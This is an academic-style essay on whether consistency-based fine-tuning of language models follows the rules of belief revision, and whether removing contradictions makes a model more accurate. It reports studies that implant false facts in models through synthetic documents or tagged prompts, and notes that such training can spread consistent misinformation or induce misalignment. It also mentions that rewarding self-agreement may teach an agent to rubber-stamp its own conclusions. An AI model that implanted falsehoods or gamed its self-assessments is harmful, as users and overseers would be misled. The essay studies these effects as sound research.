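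## Whether fine-tuned models obey the rules of belief revision

Deductive Closure Training uses a model's confidence in each statement to decide which statements to keep. These confidences serve as the ordering that AGM revision requires but does not specify, so the procedure can be compared with AGM revision one postulate at a time.

### A distance rule with weights

Start by giving every statement the label the model prefers, and let $p_j \geq 0.5$ be the model's confidence in that label. Changing the label multiplies the product that Deductive Closure Training maximises by $(1-p_j)/p_j$. If an assignment $T$ changes the labels of the statements in a set $F$, then

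$$\log \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j) = \sum_j \log p_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in F} \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

The first sum is the same for every assignment, so the most probable consistent assignment is the one that changes beliefs with the smallest total log-odds, $\log \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$.

Dalal's rule also picks the nearest consistent world, but it counts every change equally. Here the penalty for changing a belief is the log-odds of its confidence: 0.20 for a confidence of 0.55, 1.39 for 0.80, 1.73 for 0.85 and 4.60 for 0.99. This protects strong beliefs much better than BeliefBank's solver, because it would take 23 answers with confidence 0.55 to outweigh one with confidence 0.99, whereas two can be enough in the solver. Entrenchment protects them even more, since no number of weak beliefs can outweigh a strong one.

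For a fixed list of statements with fixed confidences, these costs rank all the worlds. If the model's preferred labels are consistent, the worlds that fit them rank first. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem then implies that moving to the highest-ranked worlds where a new statement is true satisfies all eight AGM postulates. Deductive Closure Training doesn't achieve this because it generates a new list for each seed and checks only some of the logical relations between its statements.

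Akyürek and colleagues check each generated statement only against the seed, and a false seed puts no restriction on the other labels. So the seed stays true only if its log-odds are greater than the combined log-odds of all the objections to it, which are the contradictions that the model believes and the implications that it disbelieves.

### Counting the same belief twice

Extensionality fails because each wording of a belief counts separately. When "safe to eat" was the seed, adding the death cap's Latin name overturned it. The seed's log-odds of 1.73 are higher than the 1.39 for "death cap" alone but lower than the combined 2.77 for two wordings. "Safe" would need a confidence above 0.94 to outweigh two wordings and above 0.98 to outweigh three.

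Restating the seed doesn't make the program more likely to label it true. Suppose the model also generates the implication "this mushroom is edible", with confidence 0.85. The model already believes this, so it doesn't count against the seed, but it doesn't count in favor either, because the procedure lets an implication be true when the seed is false. The program therefore labels "safe to eat" false but keeps "edible" and both versions of "death cap" as true, then trains the model on these contradictory labels.

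A program that checked every pair of statements would avoid that contradiction, but it would still count each wording separately. The combined penalty for rejecting "safe" and "edible" would be 3.47, so the program would keep them over the two versions of "death cap". This favors whichever belief the model restates more often. Grouping statements with the same meaning before weighing them would prevent double counting, except among statements that merely rest on the same evidence, such as "this is a death cap" and "this mushroom can destroy the liver".

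### Success, consistency, inclusion and repeated revision

The table compares the labels that each of the two training methods chooses, before any fine-tuning, with the main rules of belief revision.

| Rule | Deductive Closure Training | Internal Coherence Maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Holds for a trusted seed, fails for the model's own seeds | Fails, because the search can change or discard a new label |
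| Consistency | Holds only between the seed and each generated statement | Not guaranteed, because a conflict only lowers the score |
| Inclusion | Fails when a generated "implication" is merely plausible | Fails, because labels follow patterns as well as logic |
| Extensionality | Fails, because each wording counts separately | Fails for the same reason |
| Repeated revision | No rule for how confidences should change | No ranking to carry over from one run to the next |

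**Success.** Deductive Closure Training guarantees success only for trusted seeds. When the model generates its own seeds, the method is closer to Hansson's semi-revision. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) has no incoming statement in the AGM sense. The nearest equivalent is the label the search proposes for another example. The search may change this label to repair a conflict, or discard it if it lowers the score.

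**Consistency.** Deductive Closure Training never compares statements generated from different seeds, so it can also train on statements that contradict each other. After the full procedure, the model called both of two contradictory claims true in 19.2 percent of pairs. After training on the generated contradictions without the implications, it did so in only 12.0 percent, although it labeled both claims correctly in slightly fewer pairs.

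In ICM, conflicts can remain even after the step designed to remove them. Wen and colleagues' algorithm replaces a conflicting pair of labels only if this raises the total score, and removing one conflict adds only 2 points. If the replacement also lowered the probability of one other label from 0.90 to 0.86, that would subtract about 2.3 points at the starting weight, so the algorithm would keep the conflict.

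Deductive Closure Training breaks inclusion by adding beliefs that don't follow whenever the model outputs a good guess in place of a deduction, as with the basketball player and Finland. ICM breaks inclusion by design, because it is meant to extend a pattern to new cases. ICM can also break vacuity, since its search returns to examples it has already labelled and may relabel them when nothing conflicts. These violations are not always faults, because learning from examples requires going beyond what follows logically, and Lin and Kelly give good reasons to reject vacuity.

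**Repeated revision.** In Deductive Closure Training, the ranking that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates govern comes from the model's confidences, and fine-tuning changes those in ways the procedure does not specify. Suppose training on "safe to eat" raises the model's confidence from 0.85 to 0.99 without any new evidence about the mushroom. The penalty for overturning the belief rises from 1.73 to 4.60, so overturning it now takes four statements with confidence 0.80 instead of two. A belief that won narrowly is now hard to overturn, even though it would have been removed if events had happened in a different order.

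AGM treats revision as a function, so the same input always gives the same output. ICM can give different answers to the same problem, because it starts from random labels and makes some random choices as it runs. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy varied slightly more between runs when the starting labels were random than when they were correct.

### Revising beliefs within a prompt

A method can have a flawed design and still produce a model that revises its beliefs well, so researchers need to test the model's behaviour separately. Most existing tests put both the old beliefs and the new information in the prompt, so they measure how a model reasons about that text, not how training changes the beliefs stored in its weights.

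*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests models directly against the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they often changed more than necessary and gave up beliefs unrelated to the new information. Over several revisions, they kept information that the prompt had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but deteriorated faster over repeated ones. Both date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

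The benchmark is stricter than AGM in counting the loss of unrelated beliefs as a failure. Full-meet revision also loses them, yet it satisfies all eight postulates. The models do fail to keep change minimal, but the postulates only partly capture that aim.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, studied what happens when a belief loses one of its reasons. In their simplest task, a model chooses between three candidates. It should choose the one with priority, or the one with the highest score if none has priority. If the user withdraws the statement that candidate B has priority, the model should still choose B if B has the highest score, and otherwise switch to the candidate who does.

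All ten open models (4 to 32 billion parameters) chose correctly before the withdrawal. The table gives their average accuracy afterwards on this task and on two sets of logic problems.

| Task | Reasoning first | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | no | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Choosing a candidate | yes | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| FOLIO (logic) | no | 30.9% | 81.3% |
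| FOLIO (logic) | yes | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | no | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | yes | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The models tended to give up the conclusion along with the reason, so the high scores in the last column partly reflect a general readiness to change the answer. On a fourth task, tracking where people and objects are, the models that answered directly did slightly worse when the answer should change. In some written reasoning, a model treated the loss of priority as disqualifying the candidate and compared only the other two candidates. That confuses contraction with revision, since withdrawing "B has priority" asserts nothing against B. Hansson's relevance condition for belief bases would rule out this mistake, because the scores alone still imply that B should win.

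Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the unchanged answers by only 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Fine-tuning on examples of withdrawal helped much more on the task the models were trained on, but the gains on other tasks were modest and uneven. This suggests the models learned to handle a particular kind of problem more than they learned a general rule of contraction.

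*Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier test of about 30 models, in which those that were better at changing a conclusion were often worse at keeping one. But the test's standard for a correct change differs from AGM's. In one example, the prompt says that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It then adds that she will study late in the library if the library stays open. The expected answer becomes "she may or may not study late", because people take the addition to mean that the library has to be open. Taken literally, the addition conflicts with nothing, so vacuity requires the model to keep its conclusion that she will study late, and a model that follows the postulates could fail the test.

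Training can also change how a model treats information in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept statements placed inside a special tag. When a user argued against a false statement in the tag, the original model maintained it in 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 to 55 percent for the trained models. A tool that reads words out of the network's internal activity also found far fewer words about falsity when the statement was inside the tag than when it was outside. So training can make a model come close to satisfying the success postulate for one marked source, although the trained models still abandoned the statement about half the time.

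### Revising beliefs in the weights

The best evidence on stored beliefs comes from experiments that train a model on a false fact and see what else changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the parts of the network associated with the fact, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the fine-tuning, another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true.

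Only training on the synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that models applied to related tasks and kept when challenged. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the belief could affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of these beliefs also persisted when the model was told to ignore recent training and reason from first principles, and when it debated a second model that pointed out contradictions. Prompted models used the false facts too, but often abandoned them under pressure. Direct edits often taught a model one aspect of a fact but not its consequences.

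Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had accepted the new belief in some contexts without giving up the old one, so it partly violated the rules of success and consistency.

The method also leaves the hardest part of revision, deciding what else must change, to the people who design the documents. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, either the length of the year would change or something else would have to keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues settle such questions in a long description of the imagined world before they generate the documents. In AGM terms, they choose the most plausible world and train the model to adopt it. The experiment shows that a model can adopt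 a coherent alternative when someone supplies it, but not that the model would find the right one alone.

This probably explains much of the difference from the small model that Hase and colleagues tested, which learned a new sentence but almost none of its consequences. Their edits also made the model less coherent in one way. The probabilities of a sentence and of the same sentence followed by "is true" differed by 0.40 on average before editing and by 0.52 afterwards. The edits had raised the probability of one wording more than that of the other, which is another failure of extensionality.

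Continued self-training may help a model update related beliefs when it learns a new fact. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, gave new evidence to models trained in the same artificial ranking language as in their earlier work. The models adjusted related beliefs in rough agreement with Bayesian learning while they kept training on their own texts, but did not stay coherent in the same way without this self-training. This is encouraging, but the consequences of a new fact are unusually easy to work out in a language that can only rank items.

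Other experiments looked at damage to beliefs that should have stayed the same. For *Believe It or Not*, the researchers had to mix in ordinary web text and mark the synthetic documents, because otherwise the model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) replaced facts in four models of 2 to 31 billion parameters and found that changes to popular knowledge caused more errors in other facts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that training a model on false outcomes of real news events can induce misalignment, meaning harmful or unintended behaviour that goes well beyond the event. A true update can be indistinguishable from a false one for a model that has learned the opposite. No postulate of belief revision covers this kind of side effect, because the theory deals only with beliefs.

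Repeated changes to the weights cause forgetting, whereas lexicographic revision would keep an earlier fact as long as it was compatible with the later ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes writing invented facts into a model one after another. The model retained facts better when trained on varied examples than on one repeated sentence, but the repeated sentence also changed the weights more, which may explain some of the difference. The paper suggests, on indirect evidence, that the forgotten facts may still be stored in the model but no longer accessible.

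### Training described as revision

Aravanis argues that training some small networks already has the form of belief revision. These networks have inputs of 0 or 1 and, in the simplest case, one output, which a threshold turns into 0 or 1. Each pattern of inputs counts as a possible world. The network's belief set is everything that is true in all the worlds for which it outputs 1.

For example, Aravanis trained a network to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, were 1. At first it output 1 for all eight patterns, so it believed only logical truths. It then output 0 for the pattern with three zeros, which amounts to believing "$a$ or $b$ or $c$". Its belief next became "$a$ or $b$", and finally the correct rule. Over these four stages, its accuracy rose from 50 to 62.5, 75 and 100 percent.

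Aravanis had earlier proved that any such step is equivalent to a full-meet revision by some sentence followed by a full-meet contraction by another. The newer work replaces these with lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction, which satisfy postulates for repeated change that full-meet revision violates. This relies on the assumption that once the network gives the answer for a pattern that it will have at the end of training, it never changes that answer. Aravanis says that this is "not guaranteed by design", but observed it in the three-input network and in another that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 small images.

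The theorem doesn't show that training follows a revision rule, because it lets us choose the sentences after seeing the result. One sentence can remove exactly the worlds that the network dropped, and the other can add exactly those it gained. With full-meet operations, this works for any change, including one that makes the network worse. In the example, the third stage corresponds to revising by "$a$ or $b$", but the network was trained on eight labelled input patterns, not on that sentence. To show that training follows a revision rule, we would have to derive the sentence from the training data and predict the next belief set. Also, the worlds in this model are input patterns, so the result doesn't show how a language model would revise its beliefs about mushrooms.

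### Whether the rules apply at all

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model that contradicts itself is irrational or arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it. If a language model is also arational, breaking a rule of belief revision is not a failure for it.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a system can carry information, or even represent the world, without having beliefs. We can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing. Similarly, a model can carry the information that Paris is the capital of France without knowing or believing it. And someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, whereas someone who believes it is mistaken. Because of this difference, Hofweber and colleagues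 doubt that models trained only to predict text have beliefs, but allow that rewarding truthfulness can produce them.

A weakness of this argument is that the reward usually comes from people's ratings, which track what the raters think is true. If the standard is whatever training rewards, it might be plausibility to raters. The argument is stronger for training on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to arithmetic problems.

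Hase and colleagues doubt that a model imitating many authors has one set of beliefs to revise. If the model is more like a database, they say, the people who built it are responsible for its contradictions. Even if it has beliefs of its own, a few steps of fine-tuning need not trigger any process for revising them, because learning to predict a fixed body of text or training on fixed ratings doesn't require the model to take in new information over time. But they also cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning, which looks like a rudimentary form of rational revision. Wilie and colleagues say more firmly that changing a model's weights is not a rational process of the model itself.

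Researchers also disagree about whether even a rational agent should follow the AGM postulates. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) treats real-world counterexamples to the postulates as cases of irrational revision. This makes the postulates a definition of rationality, so it doesn't answer someone who, like Lin and Kelly, thinks the revision in the counterexample is the sensible one.

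The practical case for consistency does not depend on this dispute. A field guide that called the same mushroom deadly on one page and safe on another would be dangerous, although nobody would call the book irrational. The dispute does affect how to interpret a failed revision. Hase and colleagues point out that when an edit does not spread to related beliefs, the fault may lie in the editing method, in the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or in its tendency to imitate the people who wrote its training text. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and current tests cannot reliably distinguish them.

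## Whether removing contradictions makes a model more accurate

Removing a contradiction makes a model more accurate on average only if the method for choosing which claim to reject does better than chance. Suppose a model calls two contradictory claims true when exactly one of them is, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Rejecting one by coin toss always removes the contradiction, but the model ends up right about both claims half the time and wrong about both the other half, so its average accuracy doesn't change.

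### Consistent stories can be false

Philosophers know this problem from coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by its fit with the believer's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. The first is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and have no connection with the world. The second is that any coherent set may be contradicted by another that is equally coherent. Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. On this view, coherence can add to the credibility that beliefs already have, much as agreeing testimony can convict someone when no single witness would be enough, but it can't create credibility from nothing.

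Two impossibility results from the 2000s count against even this weaker view, although it seems to suit consistency-based fine-tuning, since a trained model is right about many things before anyone repairs it. The results concern whether coherence is truth-conducive, meaning that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

Philosophers have proposed many measures of coherence. The joint probability of the statements is a poor one. If two witnesses both name John as the thief, they agree better than a witness who names "John or James" and another who names "John or Mary", yet in both cases the two reports are jointly true only if John did it. Tomoji Shogenji suggested dividing the joint probability by what it would be if the statements were independent:

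$$\text{coherence} = \frac{P(\text{every statement is true})}{\prod_{i} P(\text{statement } i \text{ is true})}$$

Others measure how far the statements overlap. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that the choice doesn't matter, because no measure that depends only on the probabilities of the statements can be truth-conducive. They imagine $n$ independent sources that each report one statement. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly $i$ of the statements are false, and let $x$ be the probability that a source reports a false statement divided by the probability that it reports a true one. After all the reports, the probability that every statement is true is

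$$\frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} a_i x^i}$$

Their counterexample compares two sets of three statements.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None false | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| **All true, given reliable sources ($x = 0.1$)** | **61%** | **65%** |
| **All true, given unreliable sources ($x = 0.5$)** | **17%** | **15%** |

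When the sources are reliable, the main danger is a single mistake, and set 2 is more likely to be true because it is less exposed to that. When they are unreliable, two mistakes together become more of a concern, which hurts set 2 more. The set more likely to be true changes at $x = 0.2$. A measure of coherence has to rank the sets without using $x$, so whichever set it puts first, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

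Erik Olsson proved a similar result for the simplest case, in which two witnesses say the same thing. In his version, the agent can revise its estimate of the witnesses' reliability as the reports come in.

Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the mistake is to assume that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Other philosophers accept that coherence is not truth-conducive but defend a looser connection between coherence and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also more probable. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose choosing between coherence measures by how well they indicate truth, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when more direct evidence is unavailable. Philosophers can also defend the claim that coherence is truth-conducive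 by holding more factors equal, but if they hold enough factors equal, the claim becomes true by definition.

A contradictory set of statements must contain at least one falsehood, but a coherent set can be entirely false. Contradictions are therefore good evidence that a model needs correcting, even though their absence is weak evidence that it doesn't. Both impossibility results also assume that the sources are independent. That assumption favors coherence as evidence of truth, and it is unrealistic for statements that all come from one network.

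### The guarantee for Deductive Closure Training

Akyürek and colleagues give a formal argument that their method can raise accuracy. Their Proposition 1 covers a simplified version in which the model writes a question and answer as a seed, then uses the pair as a hint when it answers a related question $q$. It trains on the results until it has learned everything it can from an unlimited supply of seeds. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers $q$ correctly before this training. The proposition has two conditions:

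1. Whatever the seed question was, the seed answer is correct with probability at least $p^*$.
2. After a correct hint, the model answers $q$ correctly with an average probability of at least $p/p^*$.

If both hold, training doesn't lower the probability of a correct answer to $q$, and raises it if the model sometimes answers correctly after a wrong hint. The trained model's probability is an average over all the hints, right and wrong. Leaving out the wrong hints can only lower the total, and what remains is at least $p^* \times p/p^* = p$.

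Suppose seeds are right at least 80 percent of the time. For the guarantee to apply to a question that the model answers correctly with probability 0.60, a correct hint must raise that probability to at least 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. If correct hints raise it to 0.90, the trained model will be right with probability at least 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A question that starts at 0.85 would need 0.85 / 0.80 = 1.06, which is impossible, so the guarantee can never apply when the model is already right more often than its seeds are guaranteed to be. For such questions, the result also depends on how the model responds to wrong hints. If a correct hint raises 0.85 to 0.95 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.40, training leaves the model at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84, slightly worse than before.

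The argument also depends on a particular kind of incoherence. If the model's probabilities were coherent, its answer without a hint would equal the average of its answers with hints, and training would change nothing. Training can help only because the model leaves some of its information unused until it gets a hint. Since the simplified version doesn't check for contradictions, the proposition can't show that removing them helps.

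Akyürek and colleagues used pairs of claims with opposite truth values in their experiments. They don't list how often the model called both claims in a pair false, but we can calculate this from their figures.

| Training | Both called true | Both called false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 72.2% |
| With contradictions but no implications | 12.0% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
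| Full procedure | 19.2% | 27.6% | 73.0% |

Training with the generated contradictions left two-fifths fewer contradictory pairs than training on seeds alone, but accuracy did not improve. Mostly, the model had become more likely to reject both claims in a pair. Rejecting both is still one mistake per pair, but a program that looks for contradictions will often miss it because both claims could be false. Zendaya, for example, could have grown up in neither the US nor Scotland. The result comes from one small model and one set of claims, and differences of a point mean little, but it is a clear case of a model becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate.

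### Coherence as compression

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu et al.) gives a more general account of why training for coherence might work. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by their joint probability under the pretrained model. A set with probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits to write down in a code based on that model, so the most coherent set compresses best. Answers that follow a common pattern take fewer bits to describe than unrelated exceptions.

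In their example, a person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.30. Otherwise the person has mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, and each of those four combinations has probability 0.175. Mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries takes 2.51, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer. Yet mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.30), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin.

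Here, making the answers coherent lowers accuracy on individual questions, even though the probabilities are exactly right. Guessing mayonnaise twice gives the best chance of getting both answers right, but guessing mustard and ketchup gets more of the individual answers right, 35 percent instead of 30. A user who asks a model one question at a time would prefer the second policy.

The proven guarantees apply when there are also some labelled examples. The method looks for answers that match the labels and are short to describe. Let $L$ be the number of bits it takes to describe the correct answers, and $N$ the number of labelled examples. With probability $1-\delta$, accuracy is at least

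$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4L + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Suppose the correct answers to 100 yes-or-no questions take 50 bits to describe, half as many as a model that guesses would need. Guaranteeing 80 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence then takes about 5,300 labels. A better model that describes the same answers in 10 bits reduces this to about 1,300, but that is still far more labels than there are questions, so the formula isn't a practical guide to how many labels to collect.

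Theorem 5.5 shows that the guaranteed accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that produced the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation because it has learned from the largest sample. But a pretrained model approximates what people write, so the true answers are the short ones where people mostly write the truth, but the false answer may be shorter where a misconception is popular.

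The theorem also applies only to extremely unlucky outcomes. In the 50-bit example, $\delta$ would have to be far smaller than one in a quadrillion. Qiu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that a method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than other methods on typical problems. They haven't compared it with those methods.

Neither guarantee covers training with no labels, which is how people use Internal Coherence Maximization. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument but no proof, that maximising coherence alone can have the same effect, because the pretrained model has already absorbed its training examples. They argue that the method would not settle on just any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, because most of these contradict the pretraining text and therefore score badly. They leave open whether the text is enough to single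 out one best set of answers. They also warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large if the questions are unrelated to what the model learned before.

Qiu and colleagues' preliminary experiments are encouraging but hard to interpret. In one, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 arithmetic problems, then spent 40 rounds replacing some answers while using others as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 percent, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. On 200 separate problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. Some early runs collapsed, and the researchers suspect the search was settling on answers that were coherent but poor. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt. Meta reports 44.4 percent for the same model with a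 different prompt, so much of the gain may have come from drawing out an ability the model already had.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. Qiu and colleagues then measured coherence as how much more probable the solutions were together than separately, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure, and the honest solutions scored higher. But the errors in this experiment were deliberate, and solutions that all contain the same sincere mistake might be as coherent as correct ones.

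### When many statements share one mistake

Jury-style guarantees depend on mistakes being independent. Suppose 101 statements bear on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 0.60 probability of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Now suppose a misconception in the training text lowers the probability to 0.30 on one question in five, and the probability is 0.675 on the others. The average is still 0.60, but the majority is right on only 80 percent of questions, and adding more statements can't raise that figure.

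The level of agreement among the statements also doesn't show when the majority answer is wrong. On questions with a misconception, 70 percent of the statements agree on the wrong answer, which is close to the 67.5 percent that agree on the right answer on the other questions.

Letting unreliable voters abstain doesn't solve this. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the jury theorem to agents who first learn from a series of tasks how reliable they are, then vote only if they are confident enough. Karge suggests that this could reduce false answers from groups of language models. But the theorem still assumes that errors are independent and that each agent is equally reliable on all tasks. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time overall would become confident enough to vote, and would still vote when the misconception comes up. It would also need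 feedback on which of its answers were right, which unsupervised training doesn't provide.

Discussion between different models improves accuracy somewhat. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three and had them discuss a problem until they agreed. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar, the average of a group's initial estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the agreed estimate by about 2.5. Discussion also brought the models' ratings of 100 machine-learning papers closer to the decisions of human reviewers. It did not help groups made up of copies of one model.

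This suggests that checking a model's statement against those of a different model will catch more mistakes than checking it against the model's other statements. It doesn't show how many mistakes the three families share. Their training texts probably overlap a great deal, and discussion can't correct a misconception that all three learned from the same text.

Agreement between two parts of one system can also increase without the system reasoning any better. Agolli (2026), *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers agents that judge whether their own conclusions are justified. Rewarding an agent when its conclusions and judgments agree may improve its reasoning, or may only teach it to approve whatever it concludes, and the score is the same in both cases. Something like the second outcome may have happened when generator-validator training kept raising consistency on the equation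 task while the share of correct answers fell.

Agolli argues that a self-assessment's general reliability is a poor guide to whether it should overrule a conclusion, because overruling only makes a difference when the two disagree. Suppose conclusions are right 90 percent of the time and assessments 85 percent, with independent errors. They disagree in 22 percent of cases. The conclusion is right in 13.5 percent of all cases and the assessment in 8.5 percent, so letting the assessment overrule the conclusion would throw out more good conclusions than bad ones. Agolli recommends treating a disagreement as a reason to check further, which seems right whenever checking is possible. Consistency-based fine-tuning usually has to favor one side of a contradiction without new evidence, and it can settle on the wrong pattern, as most methods did with Canavan and colleagues' political statements.

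### Making a model coherent around a falsehood

Another way to separate coherence from truth is to train a model on something false and see whether its other beliefs follow. Akyürek and colleagues did this by testing their method on invented facts, counting an answer as correct if it followed from the invention. With 1,000 invented facts, their method scored 15.4 percent. MEMIT, which edits the network's weights directly, scored 11.1 percent with ten facts and 0.6 percent with 1,000. Training on consequences therefore spreads a falsehood further than direct editing does, just as it would spread a truth. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to make a model produce consistent misinformation.

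The false documents that Slocum and colleagues used had a similar effect on a much larger model. The model believed the inverse cube law of gravity less firmly than the wrong oven temperature, presumably because the law conflicts with much else the model has learned. If that explanation is right, coherence protects a model against falsehoods that conflict with many of its other beliefs, but not against those that conflict with hardly any, like the oven temperature. A repair procedure should likewise be good at removing the first kind and poor at removing the second.

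### An experiment to separate truth from agreement

Most of the experiments compare a repaired model with an unrepaired one. Repair makes the labels more coherent with each other and may also make them more accurate, so these comparisons don't separate the two effects. Wen and colleagues held accuracy fixed and found that models learned less from less coherent labels. The reverse experiment, which would hold coherence fixed and vary accuracy, is missing.

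One could start with a single collection of contradictory statements and train four copies of a model on it:

- The first copy trains on the statements with the contradictions left in.
- For the second, the method under test decides which side of each contradiction to keep.
- For the third, a coin decides.
- For the fourth, an answer key decides.

The last three training sets contain equally few contradictions. If the second copy does no better than the third on new questions, then the method's choices carry no information about the truth, and any advantage over the first copy comes from consistency alone. If it does better, the gap between the second and fourth copies shows how much accuracy could still be gained. Internal Coherence Maximization would need a different control, because coin tosses also make labels harder to predict from one another. The control could use labels that are just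 as predictable from one another but track the wrong concept, such as political leaning.

The new questions should include many popular misconceptions and equal numbers of true and false claims, so that a model can't do well by rejecting everything. The score should depend on the model's probabilities, so that it can't do well by answering 0.5 every time either.

The same design could test for shared errors. Before the repair, the researchers would plant one false fact in the model and vary how many statements in the collection depend on it, from one to fifty, while keeping the evidence against it the same. If the method rejects the false fact when one statement depends on it but keeps it when fifty do, the method is counting the fact's consequences as evidence for it.

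## Whether the choice of rule is a value judgment

An experiment like that could show which repair rule leads to the fewest mistakes, but not which mistakes matter most. Because logic allows several repairs of the mushroom model's beliefs, choosing one requires some other basis, and the choice can seem to express someone's values.

Even if logic doesn't determine which rule to use, facts may still settle the question, such as how often a source is wrong. The argument that the choice is a value judgment is convincing only where the facts don't settle it either, or where someone has to act before knowing them.

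### Where each method makes the choice

| Method | What someone has to choose | Effect on the mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | The entrenchment ordering | Ordering A gives up "safe to eat", and ordering B gives up the rule. |
| BeliefBank | How much answers count relative to rules | Raising the constant from 1 to 1.2 makes the solver break the rule. |
| Belief merging | The distance, the aggregation function and the integrity constraint | Without the constraint, the Hamming sum returns an edible death cap. |
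| Deductive Closure Training | Whose confidences to use, and how many statements to generate | A second name for the death cap overturns "safe to eat". |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | The pretrained model and the other examples | Labels for similar specimens can decide the case. |

Some of these choices are empirical. Kassner and colleagues tuned BeliefBank's constant on labelled data, and anyone who doubted the number they chose could check it the same way.

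The confidences are harder to defend, because they partly reflect how often people wrote something. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents were about 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as common in the fine-tuning data. The positions in the data had a correlation of 0.88 with the positions the models took on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. We would expect this if models absorb the more common view, though it does not prove that the documents caused the positions.

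A repair procedure that uses such confidences counts a person who writes a hundred posts a hundred times. Removing duplicate documents, as was done for one of these datasets, changes the count and can affect which beliefs survive, even if nobody thinks of it as an ethical decision.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) suggest in *VAL-Bench* that a training method modelled on AGM could use the variation in training text to infer that "vaccines are good for society" is deeply entrenched and "technology is an inherent good" is not. They add that nobody yet has a way to detect contradiction or consequence directly in a network's internal representations, which such a method would need. The factual and moral parts of these examples also differ. If many people independently conclude that a vaccine prevents a disease, their agreement is evidence that it does, but it is less clear what their agreement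 that something is "good" is evidence of, apart from their approval.

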